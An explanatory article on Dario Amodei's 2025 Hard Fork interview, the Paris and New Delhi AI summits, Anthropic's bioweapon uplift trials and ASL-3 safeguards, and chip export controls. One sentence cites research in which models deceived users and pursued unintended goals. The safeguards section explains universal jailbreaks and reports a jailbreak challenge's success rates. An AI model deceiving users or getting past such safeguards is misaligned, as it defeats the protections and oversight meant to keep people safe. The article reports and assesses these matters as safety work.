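# Dario Amodei's February 2025 interview on the Hard Fork podcast

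## What was the interview, and why did Amodei criticise the Paris summit?

On 28 February 2025 *Hard Fork*, a New York Times technology podcast, published an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic is an American company that develops and sells the Claude AI models. The conversation covered Anthropic's newest model, competition with China, and what Amodei hoped and feared from AI over the following two years. He also returned to a complaint he had made just over two weeks earlier, when the AI Action Summit in Paris closed, that governments were paying too little attention to how fast the technology was moving.

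### The episode and its hosts

Amodei's background is in research. He says in *The AI Tsunami Is Here*, a podcast transcript from The Singju Post, that he worked with the computer scientist Andrew Ng at the Chinese company Baidu, spent a year at Google, and joined OpenAI a few months after it started. He led research there for several years. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had raised billions of dollars from Google, Salesforce and Amazon.

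The New York Times (2025) titled the episode *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame*. The interview is the main item in the 67-minute episode, which closes with HatGPT, a segment in which the hosts discuss recent technology stories. Amodei had been on the show before, and Anthropic had just released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This account is based on published quotations from the episode, not a full transcript.

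Kevin Roose, one of the two hosts, was then a technology columnist at the Times. The other, Casey Newton, writes Platformer, a newsletter about the technology industry. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, Newton disclosed that his boyfriend started work at Anthropic as a software engineer in January 2025, the month before the interview. Newton wrote that his boyfriend found the job independently and that Anthropic did not know of the relationship when he applied. He also wrote that his boyfriend would not pass him confidential information or act as a source, and worked on matters outside Newton's main focus on product and policy. The two live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. They got engaged in February 2026. Newton links to the disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. The relationship is more relevant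 to how hard the hosts pressed Amodei than to what he told them, and readers can check most of his complaint about Paris against public documents.

Roose and Newton stopped hosting *Hard Fork* together in August 2026, when Roose left the New York Times. Roush (2026) had reported in June, in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*, that he was leaving. On his website, Roose now describes himself as co-host with Newton of *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly podcast about AI made with the American public broadcaster NPR.

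### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The Paris summit was the third in a series of international AI summits. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The second took place in Seoul in May 2024, and France scheduled the third for 10 and 11 February 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The first two focused on safety and produced voluntary commitments.

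The French changed the summit's emphasis as well as its name. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, focused it on innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and wide access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). More than 1,000 people attended. The organisers wanted money for European AI so that the continent could compete with the United States and China. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) quotes Macron as saying that France, with its nuclear power stations, would "plug, baby, plug" rather than "drill, baby, drill". He promised less red tape but also defended regulation, saying that people would reject AI they could not trust.

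US Vice President JD Vance went further. He said his subject was AI opportunity, and contrasted it with the safety theme that had given the Bletchley Park summit its name. He made four points, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025): American AI would stay the world's "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner of other countries; excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; AI had to remain free of ideological bias and censorship; and the administration would favour workers, whom AI would make more productive and never replace. The future of AI, Vance said, "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by power stations and chip factories. Near the end he allowed that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

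Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit's declaration, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). They called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, for narrower digital divides and for less market concentration. They announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, a topic no earlier summit had discussed. They addressed danger in only one short paragraph, where they commended the work at Bletchley Park and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI do not appear in the text.

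China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about the "harder questions" of national security. Downing Street denied following Washington. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with, and the law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might have been more about sending signals to markets and trade partners than about policy. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated the government's explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. Taken at face value, the British objection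 on security was close to Amodei's.

### What Amodei wanted instead

Anthropic published Amodei's response as a statement on the summit. He began by thanking the French government, then named three subjects he thought belonged at the top of the next summit's agenda, and ended by calling the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

Amodei's argument starts from his expectation of "powerful AI", his term for AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. Because such a system would be software, its owner could run a very large number of copies at once, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asked governments to think of its arrival as they would think of a new state populated by highly intelligent people. He thought powerful AI was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Summits were about a year apart, so the earlier dates left time for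 only one or two more before it arrived.

In his written statement, Amodei first argued that democracies had to stay ahead in AI so that authoritarian states could not use it to establish global military dominance. He asked governments to give far more attention to the supply chain, meaning chips, chipmaking equipment, and cybersecurity. His main policy here was tighter limits on chip sales to China. He also wanted democracies to make "judicious use" of AI in their own defence.

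Amodei next raised two security risks. Terrorists or other non-state groups might misuse AI, for example to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI systems might act on their own in ways nobody intended. As evidence, he cited a scientific report that nearly 100 experts had published before the summit, and Anthropic's own research, in which models deceived users and pursued unintended goals even after seemingly innocuous training. By then, more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and ties the company's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Amodei welcomed these plans but did not think voluntary promises were enough. He wrote that governments should enforce transparency about the plans and help measure the risks of cyberattack, CBRN weapons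 and autonomous behaviour, with outside evaluators taking part.

Lastly, Amodei wrote that a country of geniuses in a datacenter could bring the largest change to the global labour market in human history, and that a sensible first step was to monitor what existing systems were doing. That week Anthropic had released its Economic Index, which records the economic tasks people use Claude for and whether the model assists them or does the task for them. Amodei asked governments, which have much greater resources, to take similar measurements and eventually to enact policy to make sure that everyone shares in the gains.

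The declaration supports only some of Amodei's criticism. He was too harsh on jobs, since the signatories had agreed on the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on employment, which is roughly the monitoring he wanted. He also wanted the summit to address keeping democracies in the lead, but it could hardly have done so, because China attended and its government would not have signed a text about keeping China behind. His case was stronger on security. Governments had spent two summits on the subject but gave it only a few sentences at the third, and none of those sentences dealt with the dangers he listed.

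Amodei spoke more personally about the conference on *Hard Fork*, in an answer partly transcribed by Manton Reece, a blogger who admired the interview. Addressing public officials and company leaders, he said that in 2026 and 2027 people would look back at what they had said, and he advised them to choose their words carefully: "Don't look like a fool in retrospect." He said that, apart from wanting the right outcome, he did not want to look like a fool either, and added, "I think at that conference, some people are going to look like fools."

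Amodei names nobody in the quoted passage and doesn't specify which statements would age badly, so it is hard to score as a forecast. Its dates match the early end of the range in his written statement, and he probably meant people who had talked in Paris as if powerful AI were far off. The line at the top of the episode's page is gentler: "I'm just worried that it'll be a shock to people when it happens."

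### The case for stressing opportunity

Vance gave several serious reasons for talking about opportunity. He expected AI to help doctors and nurses treat disease, raise wages, and drive an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine's, and he argued that none of this would happen if regulation deterred people from taking risks. He also said that smaller firms face endless legal costs under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and that some find it easiest to block European users altogether.

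Vance also said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are very often those who already lead the market, so when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. He did not name Anthropic, but the argument plainly applies to it. Amodei rejects the suspicion. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported that he told an interviewer a year later that warning about risks was "not in our commercial interest".

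American business groups and free-market thinkers welcomed Vance's remarks. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called them a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits about safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised a vision of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new things without first proving them harmless.

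Another argument for the Paris agenda concerned access to AI rather than deregulation. In a speech published by the United Nations, the UN Secretary-General told the summit that power over AI was "in the hands of a few" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Most of the governments present had no company at home building the most capable models of the day. They could do little about how a Californian laboratory tests its systems, but a lot about electricity, skills and access. Europe was better placed but had a similar worry. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to cut bureaucracy because the continent risked falling behind the US and China, according to Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

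Much of this is compatible with what Amodei wrote. He too thought the opportunities might exceed those of any earlier technology. Vance promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and to close off adversaries' routes to dangerous capabilities, which covers some of what Amodei wanted on the supply chain. On security, Amodei asked for transparency and measurement, which are far lighter than the precautionary regime Vance attacked. These measures would fall mostly on a handful of large developers, so the point about small firms applies less to them.

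Amodei and Vance differ mostly over how soon powerful AI will arrive. A government can reasonably build the power stations first and handle the rarer dangers as they appear if AI improves gradually over decades, but not if a "country of geniuses" might appear within two years. Vance told his audience that AI would never replace human beings, but he didn't estimate when much more capable systems would arrive or argue that they were far off. Amodei did give dates, and the strength of his criticism of the Paris summit depends on how accurate they are.

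### Did the next summit take up his demands?

Safety was again not a core theme at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) noted. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists a much broader coalition of endorsers than in Paris: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States and Britain both joined this time, as did China, Russia and Iran. The terms that all of them could accept committed them to little, and nearly every initiative in the declaration is labelled "voluntary".

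The declaration was weakest on security. Its endorsers recognised the importance of secure AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, and noted a new collection of shared tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. They did not mention CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or outside evaluators, and they did not commit to enforcing transparency about companies' safety plans. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that people had discussed such risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but that the official outcome did not include them. The American delegation did not want the declaration to go further. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected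 centralised oversight of AI and invited other countries to build on American technology.

Amodei got more of what he wanted on the economy. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the developers that made two voluntary commitments alongside the declaration. They agreed to test models more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and cultures, and to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second commitment would have Anthropic's competitors publish something very close to the Anthropic Economic Index. But Amodei had asked governments to measure the economic effects with their own resources and then act on them, and in New Delhi governments only noted voluntary principles for retraining and a playbook on workforce development.

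The declaration does not mention democracies' lead in AI, which is unsurprising given who endorsed it. The closest step came on the sidelines, where India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for secure semiconductor supply chains that aims to counter Chinese AI efforts and already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. This meets part of Amodei's request on chips, though it came from American diplomacy rather than the summit's negotiations.

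Opinions of the week differed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about AI risk, told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped that binding agreements would follow. Some policymakers thought the event continued the turn towards commerce that began in Paris, and often felt like a trade fair. The Indian government had reason to be content with that, since its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology over the next two years. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the same change favourably, as a move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

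Amodei spoke in New Delhi, days after Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru. India was by then the second-largest market for Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says India key to managing AI's promise* (2026) reports that he praised his hosts and returned to the idea of a country of geniuses, now described as a set of AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that can coordinate at superhuman speed. He offered to work with the Indian government on testing models for safety and security threats, and urged governments, companies and labour groups to prepare together for a period of economic disruption. He was more diplomatic about the contest between democracies and their rivals than he had been a year earlier, calling India the world's largest democracy and a possible leader in dealing with the risks.

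## How soon did he expect powerful and dangerous AI, and was he right?

In early 2025 Amodei was making three forecasts. The best known, from the Paris statement that Anthropic published, was that powerful AI would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He also thought that models able to help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction would come sooner, perhaps within the year. And he thought most people would notice AI's progress late, which is why he told *Hard Fork* he was worried about a "shock". Each forecast can come true or fail without the others. A model could help a terrorist long before it met Amodei's description of powerful AI, and the public could become alarmed well before either happened, or never.

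### How sure he was

The 2026 date comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He hedged it heavily, adding that powerful AI could take "much longer", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported. Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, when it told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

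Amodei gave his own odds on 10 March 2025, ten days after the episode, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was 70 or 80 percent confident that models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or maybe four years. That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so it starts at about the time his company's forecast ends. He allowed that progress might stop within months, and said people would then laugh at him for the next ten years.

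He had already warned about weapons in 2023, when he told the US Senate that AI might bring serious biological risks within two to three years, that is, by 2025 or 2026. At the Council he said that Anthropic's models were approaching that level of risk and might reach it that year.

Amodei worries about a shock because he thinks AI progresses exponentially. In a mid-2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he pointed out that something doubling every six months is only one-sixteenth of the way there two years before it arrives. People who judge AI by what it can do today will think the goal is distant until it is very close. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the doubling continues.

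### What Anthropic tests for

Amodei compares the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to biosafety levels, which require laboratories to contain more dangerous germs more strictly. Under the RSP, Anthropic sets capability thresholds and tests new models against them. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic must apply stricter safeguards to a model that has crossed the threshold. When it first applied them, Anthropic explained that they are also required for a model it has not yet shown to be well below the threshold.

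Until May 2025 Anthropic released all its models under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) or lower. At ASL-2 the company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and protects its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from opportunistic thieves. Safeguards at the next level, ASL-3, must withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. If a model needs those safeguards and they are not ready, Anthropic must take interim measures such as weakening the model, blocking some answers or not releasing it, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

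The tests are about the knowledge that worried Amodei, which is harder to find than recipes that turn up in a web search. An ASL-2 model might well describe how to make a biological weapon, but unreliably, or in no more detail than a search engine would give. Amodei told the Council that an ASL-3 model could let an unskilled person do things that today take a PhD in virology, just by following its instructions. He estimated that this would raise the number of people able to cause such destruction from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

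Anthropic runs uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the technical report released with the model, describes two of them. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide how much it could help. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

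Participants recruited through an outside company, Sepal, scored an average of 24% without Claude and 50% with it. Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. In both cases the uplift, or the ratio of the two scores, was about 2.1. Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five or more would add significant risk. To pass 2.8, the groups with Claude would have needed averages of roughly 67% and 76%. The upper threshold is of little use in a trial like this one, because even perfect plans would score only about four times the control group's 24%.

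One Anthropic employee scored 91% with Claude's help. Even so, every plan in the trials contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The company's other biological tests gave a less comfortable picture:

| Test | Result that would suggest ASL-3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans, with and without the model | Average of 80% with the model | 50% and 57% |
| Long virology task in 13 parts, done by the model itself | Above 80% (below 50% would rule it out) | 69.7% |
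| 33 questions about biological weapons | Equal to or better than experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert level in every subfield | Above the human baseline, like its predecessor |
| Multiple-choice questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four tasks | Anthropic no longer considers the test able to rule out ASL-3 |

Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold and released it under ASL-2. It also wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and said it was speeding up work on them. The *Hard Fork* episode came out a few days later.

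### The week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The decision was less calm than the system card suggests. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Amodei that, without the right safeguards, people could use the new model to help create bioweapons. The release was days away, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

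The frontier red team, the employees who look for dangerous abilities in Anthropic's models, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. The team ran tests in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while Amodei joined by video. The team offered to work through the night and finish in 72 hours. Amodei says he told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a short delay that Amodei called "painful".

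Much of this story comes from Amodei, and it flatters him. But it does show that the policy could delay a commercial release, at least briefly. It also shows how much the result depends on judgement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well in the uplift trials as the previous model, which was already on sale, yet experienced staff who looked at the new model were alarmed. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer had the final say.

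### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic released its next major model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, 83 days after the episode. It was the first model released under ASL-3, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 precautionary, saying it hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold for requiring ASL-3. The model's scores had improved to the point where Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the level above. So Amodei's warning came true in the narrow sense that Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, which is enough under the RSP to apply ASL-3.

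Anthropic designed the new safeguards to stop an amateur attacker. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), such a person would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months, and to get them would need a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals on nearly every question in a field. The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic also checks conversations afterwards with slower, more powerful classifiers, watches black markets for jailbreaks, and pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting one.

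Some evidence suggests that this works. Anthropic publicly challenged people to get a model guarded by earlier classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded with the first question, four succeeded with all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller, though, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to beat. The company also admits its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a few answers.

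### Do the tests overstate the danger?

To turn a plan into a weapon, an attacker also needs materials, equipment, persistence, and the practical skills that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. None of the tests in the table measures these things well, and a model can score very well on multiple-choice virology questions without making anyone better at growing a virus. Shortly after Anthropic released Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked whether the company's results justified ASL-3.

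Anthropic concedes most of the premise. It calls written trials much weaker proxies for the real thing and says it does not know how a score translates into actual danger. In the safeguards report, it described the possibility of AI helping individuals acquire CBRN weapons as "not yet empirically established". It defends the precaution by pointing to the possible consequences, above all from a pandemic. Some experts it consulted also thought people overrate hands-on skill as a barrier.

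The tests could also understate the risk. Participants had two days, no training in how to use the model and no criminal motive, whereas a real attacker might spend months. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a detailed review of that model's release, raised the concern that participants had less supporting software than attackers would soon have. The trials were also small. The Opus 4 trial had groups of eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), so a few gifted or lazy participants could move the average a lot. The same source listed no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or two Chinese companies.

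The objection is a good reason to doubt any precise number for the risk, but a weaker reason to skip the safeguards, which block a narrow set of requests and mostly don't affect ordinary customers. OpenAI reached a similar judgement. In June 2025 it said it expected some successors to its o3 model to reach its own "high" level of biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported. It was also concerned about "novice uplift", and its head of safety systems stressed that he did not mean entirely new kinds of biological threat. OpenAI has commercial interests much like Anthropic's, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a government laboratory's would be, but it had its own tests.

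### The prediction about code

Amodei made his most quoted forecast of that spring at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

A clip of the remark spread widely. Amodei complained to Bloomberg Businessweek that people had taken it out of context. This was partly fair, because in the same answer he had said that programmers would still decide what to build, how it should fit with other code and whether it was secure. But he had not limited the prediction to particular companies or programmers. In late 2025 Redwood Research judged that the prediction had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. Fortune (2026) found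 the prediction largely true at Anthropic and put the share of code written by AI at most other businesses at about 20% to 40%.

In February 2026 Amodei defended the prediction to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said it had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many of its customers. He recalled making it eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven, and the error makes his deadline seem later than it was. Most listeners understood the prediction to be about the software industry, and for the industry its timing was wrong, though it was about right for Anthropic.

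The share of code written by AI was also a poor measure of what he cared about. Patel objected that compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's instructions into machine code, have long written nearly all software in a sense, and Amodei agreed that counting lines was "a very weak criterion". He described a series of stages: AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of a software engineer's whole job, then all of today's job. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only after that. Progress through the early stages is a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's employees reported speed gains of only 20% to 40% in the autumn of 2025, when Claude was probably already writing most of the company's code. In an internal memo that spring, quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek, Amodei had given a 70% chance that AI would do most of Anthropic's key technical tasks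 within the year and double the company's speed.

### Powerful AI: the window is still open

The most important deadline has not passed, since "2026 or 2027" runs to the end of 2027, and "almost certainly" by 2030 leaves four more years. Amodei has mostly stood by his dates. In January 2026, when an interviewer at Davos reminded him of what he had said in Paris, he replied that it would not turn out to be "that far off", according to a transcript by A Letter a Day. The next month he told Patel that he was 90% sure of a country of geniuses in a datacenter within ten years, and that AI would do software engineering from start to finish within one or two years.

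Redwood Research has tried to make the forecast testable. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood inferred that such a system could do virtually all of the work of AI research, most of the scientific research that people can do remotely, and most remote office jobs. Under Redwood's test, Anthropic's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 has failed if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, but agreed that AI of this kind was plausible within five years.

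Redwood also worked out the progress needed along the way. By September 2026, AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months, and by December it would have to do virtually all research engineering. Redwood expected much less. METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, had found that the length of software tasks AI completes half the time had long been growing exponentially. If that trend continued, AI would complete 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026, and three-hour tasks about 80% of the time. Those are test tasks with easily checked results, and Redwood thought AI would do substantially worse on ordinary engineering work inside an AI company.

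Amodei's case depends on progress speeding up. At Davos he said he had imagined a loop in which models good at coding and AI research help build the next generation faster. Redwood agreed that such a loop could make powerful AI arrive sooner, but expected a large effect only once AI was considerably more capable. It was more sympathetic to a simpler argument, that AI had gone from hardly being able to do software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it in the year and a half before late 2025, and that another year and a half might be enough to automate the job.

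Amodei told Patel that his one basic doubt, even over long periods, was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel suggested that this showed a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalise, since people get good at both kinds of task. Amodei answered that models were already applying much of what they learned from checkable tasks to the others, so he was almost sure they would become good at those too.

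Amodei also accepts that businesses need time to put a new model to use. He told Patel that large companies take months longer than start-ups to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it. He thinks the delay will be short, and points to Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold in 2024 and again in 2025. That growth is good evidence that customers want the product, but weaker evidence that it has changed how they work. Powerful AI could therefore arrive when Amodei predicted but affect the economy more slowly than he expects.

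### Misuse and the public

The forecast about dangerous models is the closest to settled. Anthropic expected to need ASL-3 soon and did within three months, when it could not rule out the danger. By 2026 it judged that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had likely crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, with information that might save even experts substantial time, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card. It still considered the risk of catastrophe low, partly because of its safeguards. Anthropic made the forecast, wrote the threshold and ran the tests, so it was confirming its own prediction. Amodei had forecast a capability and a risk, but never said that an attack would follow by a given date.

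The public's awakening is harder to judge. For a year, Amodei himself thought it had not happened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he described his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as an attempt to "jolt people awake". In February 2026 he told Patel that the lack of public recognition had surprised him more than anything in the technology. Angelo quotes him comparing sceptics to people who see a tsunami coming and call it a trick of the light.

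By June his view had changed. Amodei wrote on his website that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months. His main example was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of its ability to find security flaws in software. He was making a claim about the evidence, which people can still ignore for a long time. He had told *Hard Fork* that people would look back on the Paris summit in 2026 and 2027, so his prediction has another year to come true.

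## Why did he want tighter chip export controls after DeepSeek?

A month before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled the American AI industry. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, in January 2025. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store. DeepSeek said training V3 cost under $6 million, while American companies were rumoured to be spending billions on comparable models. Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell about 17% because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips.

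Amodei wrote on 29 January that DeepSeek's releases made American export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", in an essay on his website titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Since October 2022, these rules had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some people thought DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had failed, and others that they had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be more efficient.

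### Was DeepSeek's model unusually cheap?

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get smoothly better at a wide range of tasks as developers spend more on training them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same quality with less computing, which he calls compute multipliers. A 2x multiplier halves the cost, so the 60% model would cost $50 million.

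When a given level of quality becomes cheaper to reach, a company with $100 million can keep the savings or spend the whole sum on a better model. In the example, doubling the effective budget adds about six percentage points. Amodei thinks companies nearly always choose the better model because more intelligence is worth so much to them. He therefore expects total spending to rise as the cost of a given level of quality falls, which is why he found the drop in Nvidia's shares "baffling". His reasoning holds as long as smarter models bring in more money than they cost.

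He then estimated how much cheaper V3 should have been on the normal trend. In 2020, his team had estimated that better algorithms alone made training about 1.68 times cheaper each year. By 2025, he guessed that the figure was about 4x. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of a year before DeepSeek trained V3, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. But Amodei considered V3 worse than Sonnet by about 2x on the scaling curve. Multiplying the two factors, he would have expected a model like V3 to cost roughly an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier.

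Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If that means between $20 million and $50 million, Sonnet cost three to eight times as much as V3, which puts DeepSeek on the trend or a little behind it. The 4x and the 2x are both his estimates, and he was comparing his own product with a rival's. But the result doesn't depend much on his low opinion of V3, because without the 2x the trend implies a cost of $24 million for Sonnet, which also fits his description.

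DeepSeek's $6 million figure also covers only the training of one model. Bank of America called it "misleading" because it omits research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed this was a third to a half of what the big American developers had.

He praised V3's engineering but found R1 much less interesting. To make R1, DeepSeek added a second stage of training, in which a model learns to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The method was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, and for a short time several companies could afford to make a good reasoning model. He expected that to end as spending on the second stage reached hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought the real news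 was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in costs.

### Millions of chips

Amodei expected powerful AI to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have the chips, and he thought the future balance of power depended on whether China would have them too.

Amodei wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. If China got the chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI. He did not expect that balance to last, since China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a larger industrial base. It might then take a commanding lead in everything. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. They might make the lead last, because AI systems can help build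 better AI systems.

DeepSeek's 50,000 chips did not worry him in the same way. He thought a billion dollars' worth of trade could be hidden but that $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek's stock was a mixture of three chips:

| Chip | Its status under the controls | How DeepSeek probably got it |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Banned from the start | Smuggling, or a shell company outside China |
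| H800 | Made with slower links between chips to fit the 2022 limits; banned in October 2023 | Bought before the ban |
| H20 | Still legal in early 2025; poor for training, good for running models | Bought legally |

Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. Amodei took DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise the company would have had only H100s. He wanted the H20 banned too, because much of a reasoning model's computation happens after training, when it answers questions.

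Amodei's own figures suggest a limit to what export controls can do. If costs fall 4x a year and the methods spread, a country with a sixteenth of its rival's chips can train a given model about two years later. Controls of that strength would therefore only delay China, which Amodei accepts. He told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible and that the United States should aim for two.

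### Autocracy and the bioweapons test

According to Benzinga's Japanese edition, Amodei said on *Hard Fork* that it matters who leads in AI because the technology could become an engine of autocracy in countries such as China and Russia, a worry he had held for ten years. He said things could turn very dark if most of a state's enforcers were no longer human. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse an order or change sides, and replacing them with software could remove that check. He played down the commercial rivalry with China and said he was relieved by reports that the Trump administration meant to tighten export controls.

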